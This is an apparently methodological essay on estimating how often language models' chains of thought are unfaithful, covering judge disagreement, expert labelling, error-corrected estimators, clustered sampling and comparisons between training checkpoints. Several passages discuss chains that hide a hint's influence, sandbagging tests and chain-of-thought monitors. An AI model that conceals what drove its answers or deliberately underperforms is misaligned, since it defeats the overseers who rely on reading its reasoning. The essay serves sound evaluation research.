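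Changing the judge affects comparisons between models because the pass rates don't all shift by the same amount. Sonnet's pass rate was 30.6 points lower than the pipeline's for Qwen3.5-27B but 2.6 points higher for Seed-1.6-Flash. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the pipeline (98.9%) and seventh under Sonnet (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B went from ninth (71.9%) to third (81.0%). The choice of judge also changes which of two OLMo models appears more faithful. The smaller OLMo-3-7B had a pass rate 8 points higher than OLMo-3.1-32B under the pipeline and 24 points lower under Sonnet.

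### A mention or a reason?

Young traces the disagreement to what counts as acknowledging a hint. In a typical example, a model writes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and says that it also arrives at B. The keyword search passes this chain because it mentions the professor. Young asked Sonnet whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the chain relies on it to reach the answer. Sonnet fails the chain because the analysis is presented as independent of the hint.

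Sonnet's verdict is better for a reader who wants to know why the model chose B. The model had given a different answer without the hint, so it probably didn't arrive at B independently. But the chain does mention the hint, which may be enough for a reader who is looking for outside influences to investigate.

The gap can't be fully explained by the pipeline and Sonnet measuring different things, although Young concludes that this is the cause and that the gap is not measurement error. According to *Lie to Me*, Young's companion study of the same data, the pipeline's panel of three models got the same "load-bearing" question as Sonnet, and only the keyword search counted a bare mention. In 722 cases, about a quarter of all the disagreements between the pipeline and Sonnet, a chain failed the pipeline but passed Sonnet. These chains had no keyword match, and most of the panel had said no where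 Sonnet said yes.

Young cut the chains to 4,000 characters for the panel, which may explain some of the 722 if the cut removed a mention of the hint. Others look like plain errors. In one of Young's examples, the model wrote that answer D best fits the "expected format", and Sonnet counted this as a reference to the answer key in the metadata.

Studies also differ in ways other than the judge. Sonnet passed 74.8% of DeepSeek-R1's chains, compared with the 39% that Anthropic reported for that model in 2025. *Lie to Me* attributes the difference to a broader standard for acknowledging a hint, more explicit hints, and possible updates to the model. One of the new hints was a direct instruction to use the information.

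### How the expert labels were made

Rates based on human labels also depend on the criterion and the judge. The 23% rate for correct answers in the data from Shen and colleagues (185 out of 790) comes from two experts' labels. Each expert first labelled every chain alone and recorded their confidence. They then discussed the cases where they disagreed or felt unsure, and refined their list of faults as they went. Finally, they checked each other's labels against the refined list and discarded any case they couldn't settle. Kappa for the final labels was between 0.81 and 0.97, depending on the subject. Two new experts would probably agree less, since these two had already discussed their disagreements and dropped the hardest cases.

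The 23% also depends on the version of the data. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) analysed a later public release of the same benchmark, in which 107 of 789 correct answers (14%) have unfaithful chains. The earlier labels are no longer public, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop comes from changed verdicts and how much from a changed selection of chains.

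Shen and colleagues tested eleven automatic detectors against their labels. They scored each one by F1, which combines two shares: how many of the chains it flagged were unfaithful according to the experts, and how many of the unfaithful chains it flagged. A perfect detector scores 100. These are averages over the 16 pairings of model and dataset, calculated from the paper's results:

| Detector | Average F1 |
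|---|---|
| Random guessing | 32 |
| Cut the chain short and force an answer | 41 |
| Insert a mistake | 45 |
| Language model judges each step | 55 |
| Language model judges the whole chain | 62 |

The whole-chain judge's F1 score was between 68 and 79 on Llama 3.1 8B but between 42 and 55 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Shen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more convincing unfaithful chains. But random guessing also scored lower on Gemini, because F1 tends to fall when there are fewer unfaithful chains to find, so part of the drop is not due to the judge.

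The ranking of the detectors is hard to interpret because the experts based their labels on signs in the text, and a language model can search for the same signs. A low F1 for cutting chains short could mean that the test measures dependence badly, or that the experts' labels don't track dependence. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) argues more broadly that human judgements of faithfulness may be unsound because people can see so little of a model's internal workings.

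### Are correct answers more faithful than wrong ones?

Studies using different criteria have reached opposite conclusions about whether correct answers come with more faithful reasoning than incorrect ones. Correct answers were more faithful under Shen and colleagues' labels, but Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) found the reverse on clinical questions in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*.

Six models answered 150 questions from a medical licensing exam and named the clinical concepts behind each answer. The models then answered each question again with the named concepts deleted one at a time. A model's score on a question is the share of named concepts whose deletion changed the answer, so a higher score is supposed to mean a more faithful explanation. Correct answers averaged 0.212 and wrong answers 0.398.

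Since some of these measures count faithful reasoning and others count unfaithful reasoning, it's easy to misread which way a result points:

| Measure | Correct answers | Wrong answers | A higher figure means | Which look more faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful by expert label (Shen and colleagues) | 23% | 52% | Less faithful | Correct |
| Unfaithful by expert label (later release) | 14% | 45% | Less faithful | Correct |
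| Average change in the answer's probability when one step is removed (Angdembay and colleagues) | 0.27 | 0.37 to 0.40 | More faithful | Wrong |
| Share of named concepts whose deletion changed the answer (Bolla and colleagues) | 0.21 | 0.40 | More faithful | Wrong |

The step-removal figures cover only the two open models, but the chains come from the same release as those behind the 14% and 45%. So the answer can flip without any change of model or question. The 0.27 is a weighted average of the figures for chains labelled faithful and unfaithful.

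The likely reason is that tests of this kind also measure how stable the model's answer is. A model that can reliably answer a question can usually still do so when a step or a symptom is missing, but a less reliable model may change its answer after any edit. Bolla and colleagues asked each question ten times and found that the more consistently a model answered, the lower its score tended to be. Because the score doesn't subtract changes that would have happened anyway, a model that guesses at random among five options will change its answer after 80% of deletions and score 0.8, far above any model in the study.

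The study's worked example shows how this could happen. The question describes a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, and the model names DiGeorge syndrome as one of its reasons. The study counted deleting that concept as changing the answer. But the syndrome doesn't appear in the study's summary of the question, so there may have been nothing to delete.

Among correct answers alone, the step-removal score averaged 0.23 for chains that the experts labelled faithful and 0.41 for those they labelled unfaithful, when the faithful chains should score higher. A random faithful chain scored higher than a random unfaithful one only a third of the time, which is worse than chance. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, while a rationalisation depends more on its text.

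They also tested this without expert labels. They took questions that a model had got wrong, added a hint to the right answer, and kept the correct answers whose chains never mentioned the hint. These chains tended to have higher step-removal scores than chains from questions the model had solved unaided, so they looked more faithful by the dependence criterion even though they failed the disclosure criterion. But the comparison is confounded because the unaided questions were easier for the model. Llama 3.1 8B also solved 59% of its hinted questions when it tried them once more without the hint, so the hint may not have caused all those correct answers.

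The experts' labels may also be biased. Angdembay and colleagues think it plausible that the experts could see which answers were right. If so, they may have looked harder for faults in the chains behind wrong answers, and part of the gap between 23% and 52% would come from the labelling. GPT-4o-mini's unfaithfulness scores also matched the labels better for correct answers. It scored a chain labelled unfaithful higher than one labelled faithful 83% of the time among correct answers and 68% of the time among wrong ones.

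### One chain, several verdicts

Zaman and Srivastava ran two tests of dependence on chains that had failed the disclosure criterion. In one, they replaced each chain with three dots, and the chain passed if the answer changed. More than 20% of the chains passed in many settings, and 60% passed for Llama-3.2-3B with one type of hint.

In the other test, they trained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and checked whether this changed the answer it gave without a chain. A chain passed if forgetting at least one of its steps changed that answer. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains passed. But this test only applies when the model gives the same answer with and without the chain, so all of these chains would fail the simplest dependence test, which removes the whole chain. Even two tests of dependence can give opposite results for the same chain, because one measures whether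 the model needs the text and the other measures whether it uses the knowledge that the text expresses.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) had a similar result when comparing two models. The researchers expected the models to rank in a particular order, based on how often each disclosed hints. All their metrics found a statistically significant difference between the models, but one that measured how necessary the chain was ranked them in the reverse order. The researchers then relied mainly on metrics that had matched the expected order. That is reasonable if disclosure and necessity are two signs of one property, but if they are separate properties, the reversed metric may have been measuring necessity correctly.

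### Errors and definitions

Suppose a model gives 100 correct answers. Ten of the 100 have invalid steps in their reasoning, 60 are answers the model would have given without its chain of thought, and five rely on a hint that the chain of thought doesn't mention. The unfaithfulness rate is then 10%, 60% or 5%, depending on the criterion.

Now suppose that two judges check the steps and report 8% and 12%. Both are estimating the same quantity, so averaging their results helps if their errors go in different directions. If both tend to miss the same kind of mistake, averaging won't help, but researchers can estimate the bias by comparing the verdicts with labels they trust. Neither method reduces the gap between the 10% and the 60%. The average of the three rates, 25%, isn't the share of answers with any particular fault.

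In Young's results, the 883-to-2 split on professor hints looks mostly like a difference in definition, while the two-way disagreements on grading hints look more like error. A lopsided split doesn't prove that the definitions differ, because a judge biased towards leniency would produce one too. A better check is to give both judges the same written standard and see which disagreements remain.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) make a similar distinction in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They study explanations that list the inputs behind a prediction, such as words in a text or entries in a loan application, rather than chains of thought. Two common tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. One test removes the listed inputs and checks whether the model's confidence falls. The other keeps only those inputs and checks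 whether confidence stays high.

They consider three possible reasons for such conflicts. People may have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, they may share an idea but fill in its details differently, or they may agree on exactly what to measure but measure it imperfectly. They argue that most of the conflicts they examined come from differences in the details. The requirement that an explanation "accurately represents the model" is incomplete until someone decides what the explanation claims. For example, a list of inputs could mean that the prediction needed them, or that they were enough to produce it.

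They propose that researchers write down three choices for every test: which altered inputs it uses, which model response counts as support for the explanation, and how it combines the results. Researchers should then justify each choice by the explanation's purpose. This would also work for chains of thought. Researchers running a dependence test, for example, would have to state whether they remove one step or all of them, and why.

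### Report a range, or choose by purpose?

Young recommends using at least two judges and reporting a range, such as 69.7% to 82.6% faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, concludes that researchers should evaluate faithfulness metrics as a family because the metrics capture different things. Running Sonnet on all 10,276 chains cost $48.99, so adding a second judge is cheap. Reporting a range also discourages readers from comparing two papers that used different judges.

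But readers may mistake a range for a margin of error and assume the truth lies in the middle. On professor hints, the range is 54% to 97%, and most of that width comes from asking two different questions. The ends also depend on which judges the researchers chose, and an even stricter judge would widen the range without making anyone less certain about what the chains contain.

One can instead choose the criterion by what the rate will be used for. A student learning from the solutions needs valid steps. Someone who plans to stop a model by reading or editing its reasoning before it acts needs the action to depend on that reasoning. Someone monitoring for misbehaviour needs the chain to show what the model is doing and what influenced it. An accurate chain serves that purpose even if the model didn't need it, so a high failure rate under the dependence criterion isn't necessarily a problem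 for monitoring.

This is a better way to choose a criterion than letting the available judges decide, but it doesn't settle every detail. Shanklin and colleagues show this with the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse a loan. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but add nothing separately. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A standard method splits the joint effect into 2 points for each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either factor in the joint effect would remove all 4 points. If the figure for credit use was a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

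If the notice is meant to help people find errors, that counts against splitting the effect. But listing the single correction that helps most can fail too. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing only one changes nothing, so neither would be listed.

Someone who wants to catch misbehaviour also has to decide whether a chain of thought passes if it mentions an influence but denies relying on it, and whether an admission in the draft counts if the visible answer leaves it out. Reporting a range can show how much the rate changes under different reasonable answers to these questions, with the criterion held fixed.

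## How is the rate estimated from samples and an imperfect judge?

Researchers who have chosen a criterion still can't read the unfaithfulness rate straight off the judge's verdicts, because they have only a sample of the policy's answers and the judge gets some of them wrong. A sound estimate takes seven steps:

1. Fix the questions, the prompt template and the sampling settings.
2. Sample several answers to each question.
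3. Keep the correct answers.
4. Have the judge apply the criterion to each of them.
5. Have people label a random subset by the same written criterion, without seeing the judge's verdicts.
6. Use these labels to correct the judge's rate.
7. Calculate an interval that allows for the limited number of questions and labels.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature in step 1 to make the results vary less, because this changes the model's behaviour and can even make the average over questions noisier. In step 5, the subset that people check has to include chains that the judge passed, because checking only the flagged chains would reveal the judge's false alarms but none of its misses.

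### Sixteen answers to one question

Suppose a model gives 16 correct answers to each of 500 questions, and 25% of these 8,000 answers come with unfaithful reasoning. If the answers were independent, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) would be √(0.25 × 0.75 / 8,000), or about 0.5 percentage points.

But answers to the same question tend to resemble each other. A model that has memorized the 5-12-13 triangle will probably recall the perimeter in most of its 16 samples, so the later samples add little information to the first few. The within-question correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance as the share of the total variation that comes from differences between questions. It is 0 if every question has the same rate of unfaithful chains, and 1 if each question's chains are either all faithful or all unfaithful.

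Medical researchers have the same problem when they treat whole clinics or schools instead of individuals. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives the usual adjustment, the design effect, for clusters of n observations:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

With n = 16 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 8.5. The 8,000 answers therefore estimate the rate about as precisely as 940 independent answers would, with a standard error of 1.4 points. The 95% interval runs from about 22% to 28%, whereas treating the answers as independent would give 24% to 26%.

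Extra samples per question soon stop helping, as these figures for the same ρ and the same 25% rate show:

| Questions | Correct answers to each | Total answers | Worth | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 500 | 1.9 points |
| 500 | 4 | 2,000 | 800 | 1.5 points |
| 500 | 16 | 8,000 | 940 | 1.4 points |
| 500 | 100 | 50,000 | 990 | 1.4 points |
| 2,000 | 4 | 8,000 | 3,200 | 0.8 points |

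Related questions cause the same problem. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller calculated a standard error of 1.34 points when accounting for the shared passages and 0.44 when ignoring them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all outputs sampled from them as one unit, which in one test reduces 670 judged outputs to 52 units.

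The easiest way to get a suitable interval is to resample whole questions, a form of the bootstrap. Each repetition consists of drawing 500 questions at random with replacement from the original 500, taking all the correct answers to each one drawn, and recalculating the rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. This works for both the pooled rate and the per-question average. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average score, but I think it is worth using here because the unfaithfulness rate's denominator changes with the number of correct answers, and the correction for judge errors complicates the rate further.

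*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the usual interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors with fewer than a few hundred data points. For the two shortcuts among DeepSeek R1's 172 correct Putnam solutions, that formula gives an interval from −0.4% to 2.8%, but a rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for rare events, runs from 0.3% to 4.1%.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

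A judge's sensitivity is the share of unfaithful chains that it flags, and its specificity is the share of faithful chains that it passes. (Papers on language-model judges often count a good response as the "positive" case, which swaps the two.) The judge's observed rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

observed = sensitivity × U + (1 − specificity) × (1 − U)

Collecting the terms in U gives:

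observed = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × U + (1 − specificity)

Solving for U gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

U = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and flags 30% of a model's correct answers as unfaithful. The corrected rate is (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.70, or 28.6%. The correction is small because the misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. But if the true rate were only 5%, the same judge would flag 13.5% of the answers, and most of the flags would be false alarms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that raw verdicts generally overstate low rates and understate high ones. For this judge, the change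 from overstating to understating happens at a true rate of about 33%.

The formula is undefined when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the denominator is then zero. Such a judge flags faithful and unfaithful chains equally often, so its verdicts carry no information about the rate. When the sum is only slightly above 1, small errors in the inputs produce large errors in the result.

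The formula can also give an impossible rate. If the judge above flagged only 8% of the answers, the corrected rate would be −3%. A judge that wrongly flags 10% of faithful chains should flag at least about 10% of all answers, so a negative result can come from chance or from error rates that don't apply to these answers.

Uncertainty about specificity matters most when the rate is low. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the formula to a rapid HIV test that came back positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women and girls. The correction lowers the estimate from 5.3% to 2.4%, but the corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mostly because specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

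All this assumes the human labels are correct. When annotators disagree as much as Uesato's did, no correction to the judge can determine the rate.

### Is the judge worth using?

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, uses the same labels without calculating sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the judge's rate on the large sample and subtract its average error on the labelled one:

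PPI = judge's rate on all answers − (judge's rate − human rate) on the labelled subset

Suppose people label 400 answers, each to a different question, and find that 120 (30%) have unfaithful chains. The judge flags 96 of those and 28 others, or 31% of the 400, so its rate is one point too high on this subset. If the judge flags 30% of all 8,000 answers, the PPI estimate subtracts that point to get 29%.

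When the judge is poor, ordinary PPI can give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by adjusting how much the judge affects the estimate. It starts from the rate in the human-labelled subset and adds a fraction, λ, of the difference between the judge's rate on all answers and its rate on that subset. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The method chooses λ to minimise the estimate's variance, so a poor judge gets little weight.

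The table compares the methods on this example. I calculated the standard errors from the published formulas, counting the 8,000 answers as 940. They are approximate because the formulas treat the labelled and unlabelled answers as independent samples.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 30.0% | 1.5 points |
| 400 human labels alone | 30.0% | 2.3 points |
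| Rogan–Gladen | 28.6% | 3.2 points |
| PPI | 29.0% | 2.3 points |
| PPI++ | 29.5% | 1.9 points |

The uncorrected judge has the smallest standard error, but standard error doesn't measure bias. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than the 400 human labels alone. Even with unlimited judged answers, its standard error would only fall to 2.4 points. Similarly, Lee and colleagues tested seven real judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two responses is better, and found that none was accurate enough for this correction to beat human labels alone.

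*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples when the labelled answers are a random subset. PPI++ therefore looks like the better default for step 6.

A few hundred labels is a realistic minimum. Lee and colleagues give an example where about 200 are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. But the corrected accuracy in that example is zero, and the interval is narrower because the method cuts off the part below zero.

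### Reusing labels from another checkpoint

Labelling is expensive, so a developer may want to reuse the same 400 labels for a later checkpoint. Reusing them with PPI is unsafe if the true rate has changed. Suppose the rate falls to 10% while the judge remains as accurate as before on both faithful and unfaithful chains. The judge would flag 17% of the new checkpoint's answers. PPI would subtract the old error of one percentage point and estimate 16%, whereas Rogan–Gladen would give the correct 10%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason.

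But the correction's advantage depends on the judge's sensitivity and specificity staying the same, and training can change how the model writes its reasoning. Suppose the true rate stays at 28.6%, but the new checkpoint's style lowers the judge's specificity to 0.80. The judge now flags 37% of the answers, and a developer who corrects this figure with the old specificity gets 39%. The flagged rate has risen by about 7 points and the corrected rate by about 10, although the true rate hasn't changed.

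*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an even worse case in real data, though for accuracy rather than faithfulness. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its sensitivity plus specificity was 1.09 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen.

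| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Uncorrected judge | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing one set of error rates made the wrong conclusion look more certain. Separate labels for each model avoided this, but no method's estimate was both accurate and precise. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity for each model, and making weaker claims when their sum is low or differs between models. However, similar sums don't guarantee an accurate comparison. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference between the sums included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically tied.

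Detectors trained to recognise unfaithful chains can also fail on new data. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on chains from other subjects, models and languages. Chains in another language caused the largest losses: five existing types of detector lost between 0.17 and 0.29 in AUROC, and one fell to 0.48, about chance level.

The sixth, SIFT, tracks the model's internal activity and lost only 0.10. But it gives no verdict on the 51% of chains that differ too much from its training data. That may be fine for someone who wants reliable verdicts on individual chains, but it makes a rate harder to estimate, because the chains it judges aren't a random sample.

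The researchers also made changes to the chains that shouldn't affect faithfulness, such as paraphrasing, and found that the existing detectors reversed their verdicts 25% to 31% of the time. They attribute over 80% of this instability to random differences between training runs, but their own breakdown supports that for only one detector. For the other five, random differences account for about 30% or less, and the rest comes from the changes to the chains. Averaging several training runs helps, and a four-run average of an older detector nearly matched SIFT on the paper's overall score (0.71 against 0.72). But averaging can't replace new labels for each checkpoint, because it doesn't remove errors that all the runs share.

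### Questions on which the hint does nothing

In hint experiments, random switches to the hinted answer are another source of error. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, describe how OpenAI deals with this. They measure how well a monitor that reads the chain can detect the effect of an intervention, such as a hint. For each question, they draw 30 samples with the hint and 30 without, and calculate:

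effect = rate of the behaviour with the hint − rate without it

At first they kept every question with a positive estimated effect. But if a hint has no effect, chance alone makes the estimate positive nearly half the time. The hint did not influence the chains of thought for those questions, so a monitor that correctly detects no influence appears to have made an error.

These false positives also distort the scoring. *OwlSight* (2026), which uses the same metric, divides the monitor's detection rate by the share of cases that the hint caused. If a hint raises the rate of a behaviour from 20% to 80%, it caused 60 of every 80 cases, or 75%, so a monitor that flags 75% of cases gets the full detection score. When the estimated effect of the hint is mostly noise, the share calculated from it is mostly noise too.

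An obvious fix is to keep only questions whose estimated effect exceeds 1.96 standard errors. However, if researchers use the same samples to select the questions and to measure the effect, the selected questions will tend to be those with lucky results, and the effect will look too large. Cross-fit filtering avoids this by splitting the samples. Guan and colleagues use 18 of the 30 in each condition to decide whether a question qualifies, and the other 12 to calculate the score. Suppose a hint has no effect, but by chance the behaviour appears in 3 of 18 samples without it and 9 of 18 with it. The question passes the filter, but the other 12 pairs of samples don't share that luck. (Arcuschin and colleagues' fresh responses for their flagged pairs served a similar purpose.)

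The filter changed the interpretation of one of OpenAI's results. In a test of sandbagging, or deliberately answering wrongly, the monitor's score appeared to drop late in a reinforcement learning run. By then, the hint's average effect had fallen towards zero and many of the wrong answers weren't the ones it suggested, so the drop didn't necessarily mean that the model was learning to hide its intentions. With cross-fit filtering, fewer than 10% of the questions qualified from about step 600 onwards, which is below OpenAI's minimum for reporting a score.

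The filter also removes questions on which the hint has a small but real effect. With 18 samples in each condition, a question on which the hint raises the rate from 20% to 40% would usually fail the filter. A disclosure rate calculated after filtering therefore mainly describes questions on which the hint had a large effect.

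## How should the rate be compared between two training stages?

Subtracting one checkpoint's unfaithfulness rate from another's can mislead even if both estimates are accurate, because the two checkpoints' correct answers come from different mixes of questions (the composition effect).

### A rise made of two falls

Suppose two checkpoints each make 1,000 attempts at easy questions and 1,000 at hard ones.

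| Checkpoint and questions | Correct | Unfaithful | Rate | Share of its correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier, easy | 800 | 80 | 10% | 88.9% |
| Earlier, hard | 100 | 50 | 50% | 11.1% |
| Earlier, all | 900 | 130 | 14.4% | |
| Later, easy | 900 | 72 | 8% | 60% |
| Later, hard | 600 | 240 | 40% | 40% |
| Later, all | 1,500 | 312 | 20.8% | |

The later checkpoint has a lower rate of unfaithful reasoning than the earlier one on both easy and hard questions, but its overall rate is 6.4 percentage points higher. This is because hard questions have a higher rate than easy ones, and they make up 40% of the later checkpoint's correct answers, compared with 11% of the earlier one's.

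This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend across groups disappears or reverses within each group. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) found a real example in chains of thought in different languages. Models' answers depended much less on the chain in languages where the models were more confident (a correlation of −0.97), but confidence and dependence were unrelated among questions in the same language.

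### Splitting the rise

Demographers have the same problem with death rates. A town full of retired people can have a higher death rate than a younger town even if its residents are healthier at every age. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer, published a way to split such a difference into two parts. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, give the formulas, which look like this for the unfaithfulness rate:

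within-group part = sum over groups of (average share × change in rate)

composition part = sum over groups of (average rate × change in share)

A group's share is its share of the correct answers, and each average is the midpoint between the two checkpoints.

| Part | Questions | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within groups | Easy | (0.889 + 0.600) / 2 × (8 − 10) | −1.49 |
| Within groups | Hard | (0.111 + 0.400) / 2 × (40 − 50) | −2.56 |
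| Composition | Easy | (10 + 8) / 2 × (0.600 − 0.889) | −2.60 |
| Composition | Hard | (50 + 40) / 2 × (0.400 − 0.111) | +13.00 |

The within-group part is −4.0 points and the composition part is +10.4, which together make the rise of 6.4.

Using the midpoints is only a convention. The within-group part is −2.9 if we weight the changes in rate by the earlier checkpoint's mix of questions, and −5.2 if we use the later checkpoint's mix. Kitagawa also had a three-part version, which here gives −2.9 within groups, +11.6 from composition and −2.3 from their interaction. The rate fell within groups under all of these methods. If the rate had risen on easy questions and fallen on hard ones, the sign could have depended on the weights.

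The composition effect matters when a developer plans to train another model on the later checkpoint's correct answers, and the relevant figure is then the 20.8%. The within-group part shows whether training made the model reason less faithfully on a given kind of question.

That part can still contain some composition effect, because two groups are a crude division. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took chains of thought from Gemma-2-9B's correct answers, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model still reached the right answer after 96% of the alterations on GSM8K, 78% on the exam questions in MMLU and 59% on the harder reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. The GSM8K figure was 93.5% when they used the same kinds of alteration as on the other two benchmarks. Among MMLU subjects, which all have the same four-option format, the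 figure ranged from 92.5% for high-school psychology to 46.3% for global facts. A model could therefore get a different overall rate on MMLU just by improving in some subjects more than in others.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to give each group of questions the same weight for both checkpoints. The Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* describes this technique, called direct standardisation, as the traditional way to remove the effects of age and sex from death rates. Half the attempts in the example are at hard questions, so each group gets a weight of one half. The standardised rate falls 6 points, from (10 + 50) / 2 = 30% for the earlier checkpoint to (8 + 40) / 2 = 24% for the later one.

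This weighting makes the rate less precise. The earlier checkpoint's 100 hard answers now count as much as its 800 easy ones, which raises the standard error of its rate from 1.2 to 2.6 points even if all the answers are independent. Wen and colleagues go further and weight each question equally. This also removes differences in difficulty within groups, but only among questions that both checkpoints solve at least once, since a question with no correct answers has no rate.

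Researchers can therefore restrict the comparison to questions that both checkpoints solve. This sometimes removes very few questions. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write formal logic programs and check them with a solver, and tested a 4-billion-parameter version after SFT and after DPO. Of 7,254 problems, both checkpoints solved 7,213 at least once in four attempts. The DPO checkpoint alone solved another 25, and the SFT checkpoint alone solved eight.

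Even when both stages are compared on the same questions, the number of correct answers per question can change. Before DPO, the same model solved 2,379 of the problems in some but not all of its four attempts. By the published figures, these problems accounted for about 25% of its correct answers. After DPO, it solved 87% of them in all four attempts, so their share rose to at least 29%. A pooled rate would therefore give more weight after DPO to the problems the model had solved less reliably, so the matched questions also need equal weights.

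The questions that both checkpoints solve are also a selected set. Suppose the 1,000 hard attempts are ten attempts at each of 100 questions. The earlier checkpoint solves 30 of the questions at least once, and the later one solves the same 30 and 50 more. The matched comparison leaves out those 50, so if the later checkpoint solves them mainly by working backwards from a guess, the comparison won't show it.

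The other 30 aren't typical hard questions either. The earlier checkpoint probably solved them because they were slightly easier, because it had memorised the answers, or because it guessed well. Lucky guesses tend to come with flawed chains, so selecting questions partly for the earlier checkpoint's luck can inflate its rate and make the later checkpoint appear to have improved.

Other tests select cases in a similar way. *RFEval* inserts flawed reasoning into a model's output and scores only the cases where that reasoning contradicts the model's own conclusion. For Olmo-3-7B, *RFEval* reports that this left 42% of cases for the base model, 70% after SFT and 73% after further reinforcement learning, so the base model's score covers a much smaller share of cases than the other two.

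The joint rate, which is the share of all attempts that are correct but unfaithful, can be reported alongside the unfaithfulness rate. It avoids selection because its denominator is all attempts, not just the correct ones. In the example, the joint rate rises from 6.5% to 15.6%, and the share of attempts that are both correct and faithful rises from 38.5% to 59.4%. But the joint rate depends on accuracy as well as faithfulness. On hard questions it rises from 5% to 24%, even though correct answers to those questions are less likely to be unfaithful at the later stage.

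The remaining option is to match by difficulty, comparing rates within groups of questions that stay the same for every checkpoint. Wen and colleagues used the base model to sort questions into easy and hard groups, then followed both groups through reinforcement learning. This keeps newly solved questions in the comparison. However, the base model has no rate for the hard group, so that group's rate can be compared between checkpoints during training but not with the base model.

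Sampling can also put individual questions in the wrong difficulty group. Researchers should use separate samples to set the groups and to calculate the rates, as in cross-fit filtering. A question that is hard for the base model may be easy for the later checkpoint, so "matched" refers only to difficulty for the model whose samples were used to set the groups.

For most comparisons, fixed difficulty groups and the joint rate are the best combination, with matched questions as a check.

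### What else can differ

The two checkpoints may need different prompt templates, because a base model that has never seen the SFT format may ignore instructions to reason first. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) found that a base version of Llama-3.2-3B followed a prompted reasoning format only 24% of the time. If the base model gets a prompt with worked examples and the SFT model gets a chat template, the difference between their rates includes the effect of the prompt. Running the later checkpoint with both prompts shows the size of that effect.

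A comparison of two stages should separately report how many correct answers come with no chain at all, since a checkpoint that often skips its reasoning could otherwise look much more or much less faithful than it is. For example, Qwen3-8B scored only 3% on the *RFEval* task of judging whether a paper should be accepted, because many of its outputs contained no reasoning text. *RFEval* reports this score but leaves it out of the overall analysis.

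Both checkpoints should use the same temperature and length limit, but the same limit can still affect them differently. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that responses close to a limit of 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong. If training makes a model write more, the limit will cut off more of its answers, probably on harder questions, and the rate, which covers only correct answers, will exclude them. Evaluators should therefore report the share of each checkpoint's outputs that reach the limit.

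The answer format affects how often guesses succeed and whether a program can read the answer. When *Breaking the Chain* (2026) trained models to be more faithful, results for Llama-3.1 8B varied between training runs on two datasets, mainly because the model didn't always follow the required output format. A training stage that only teaches a model to format its answers can change which answers count as correct.

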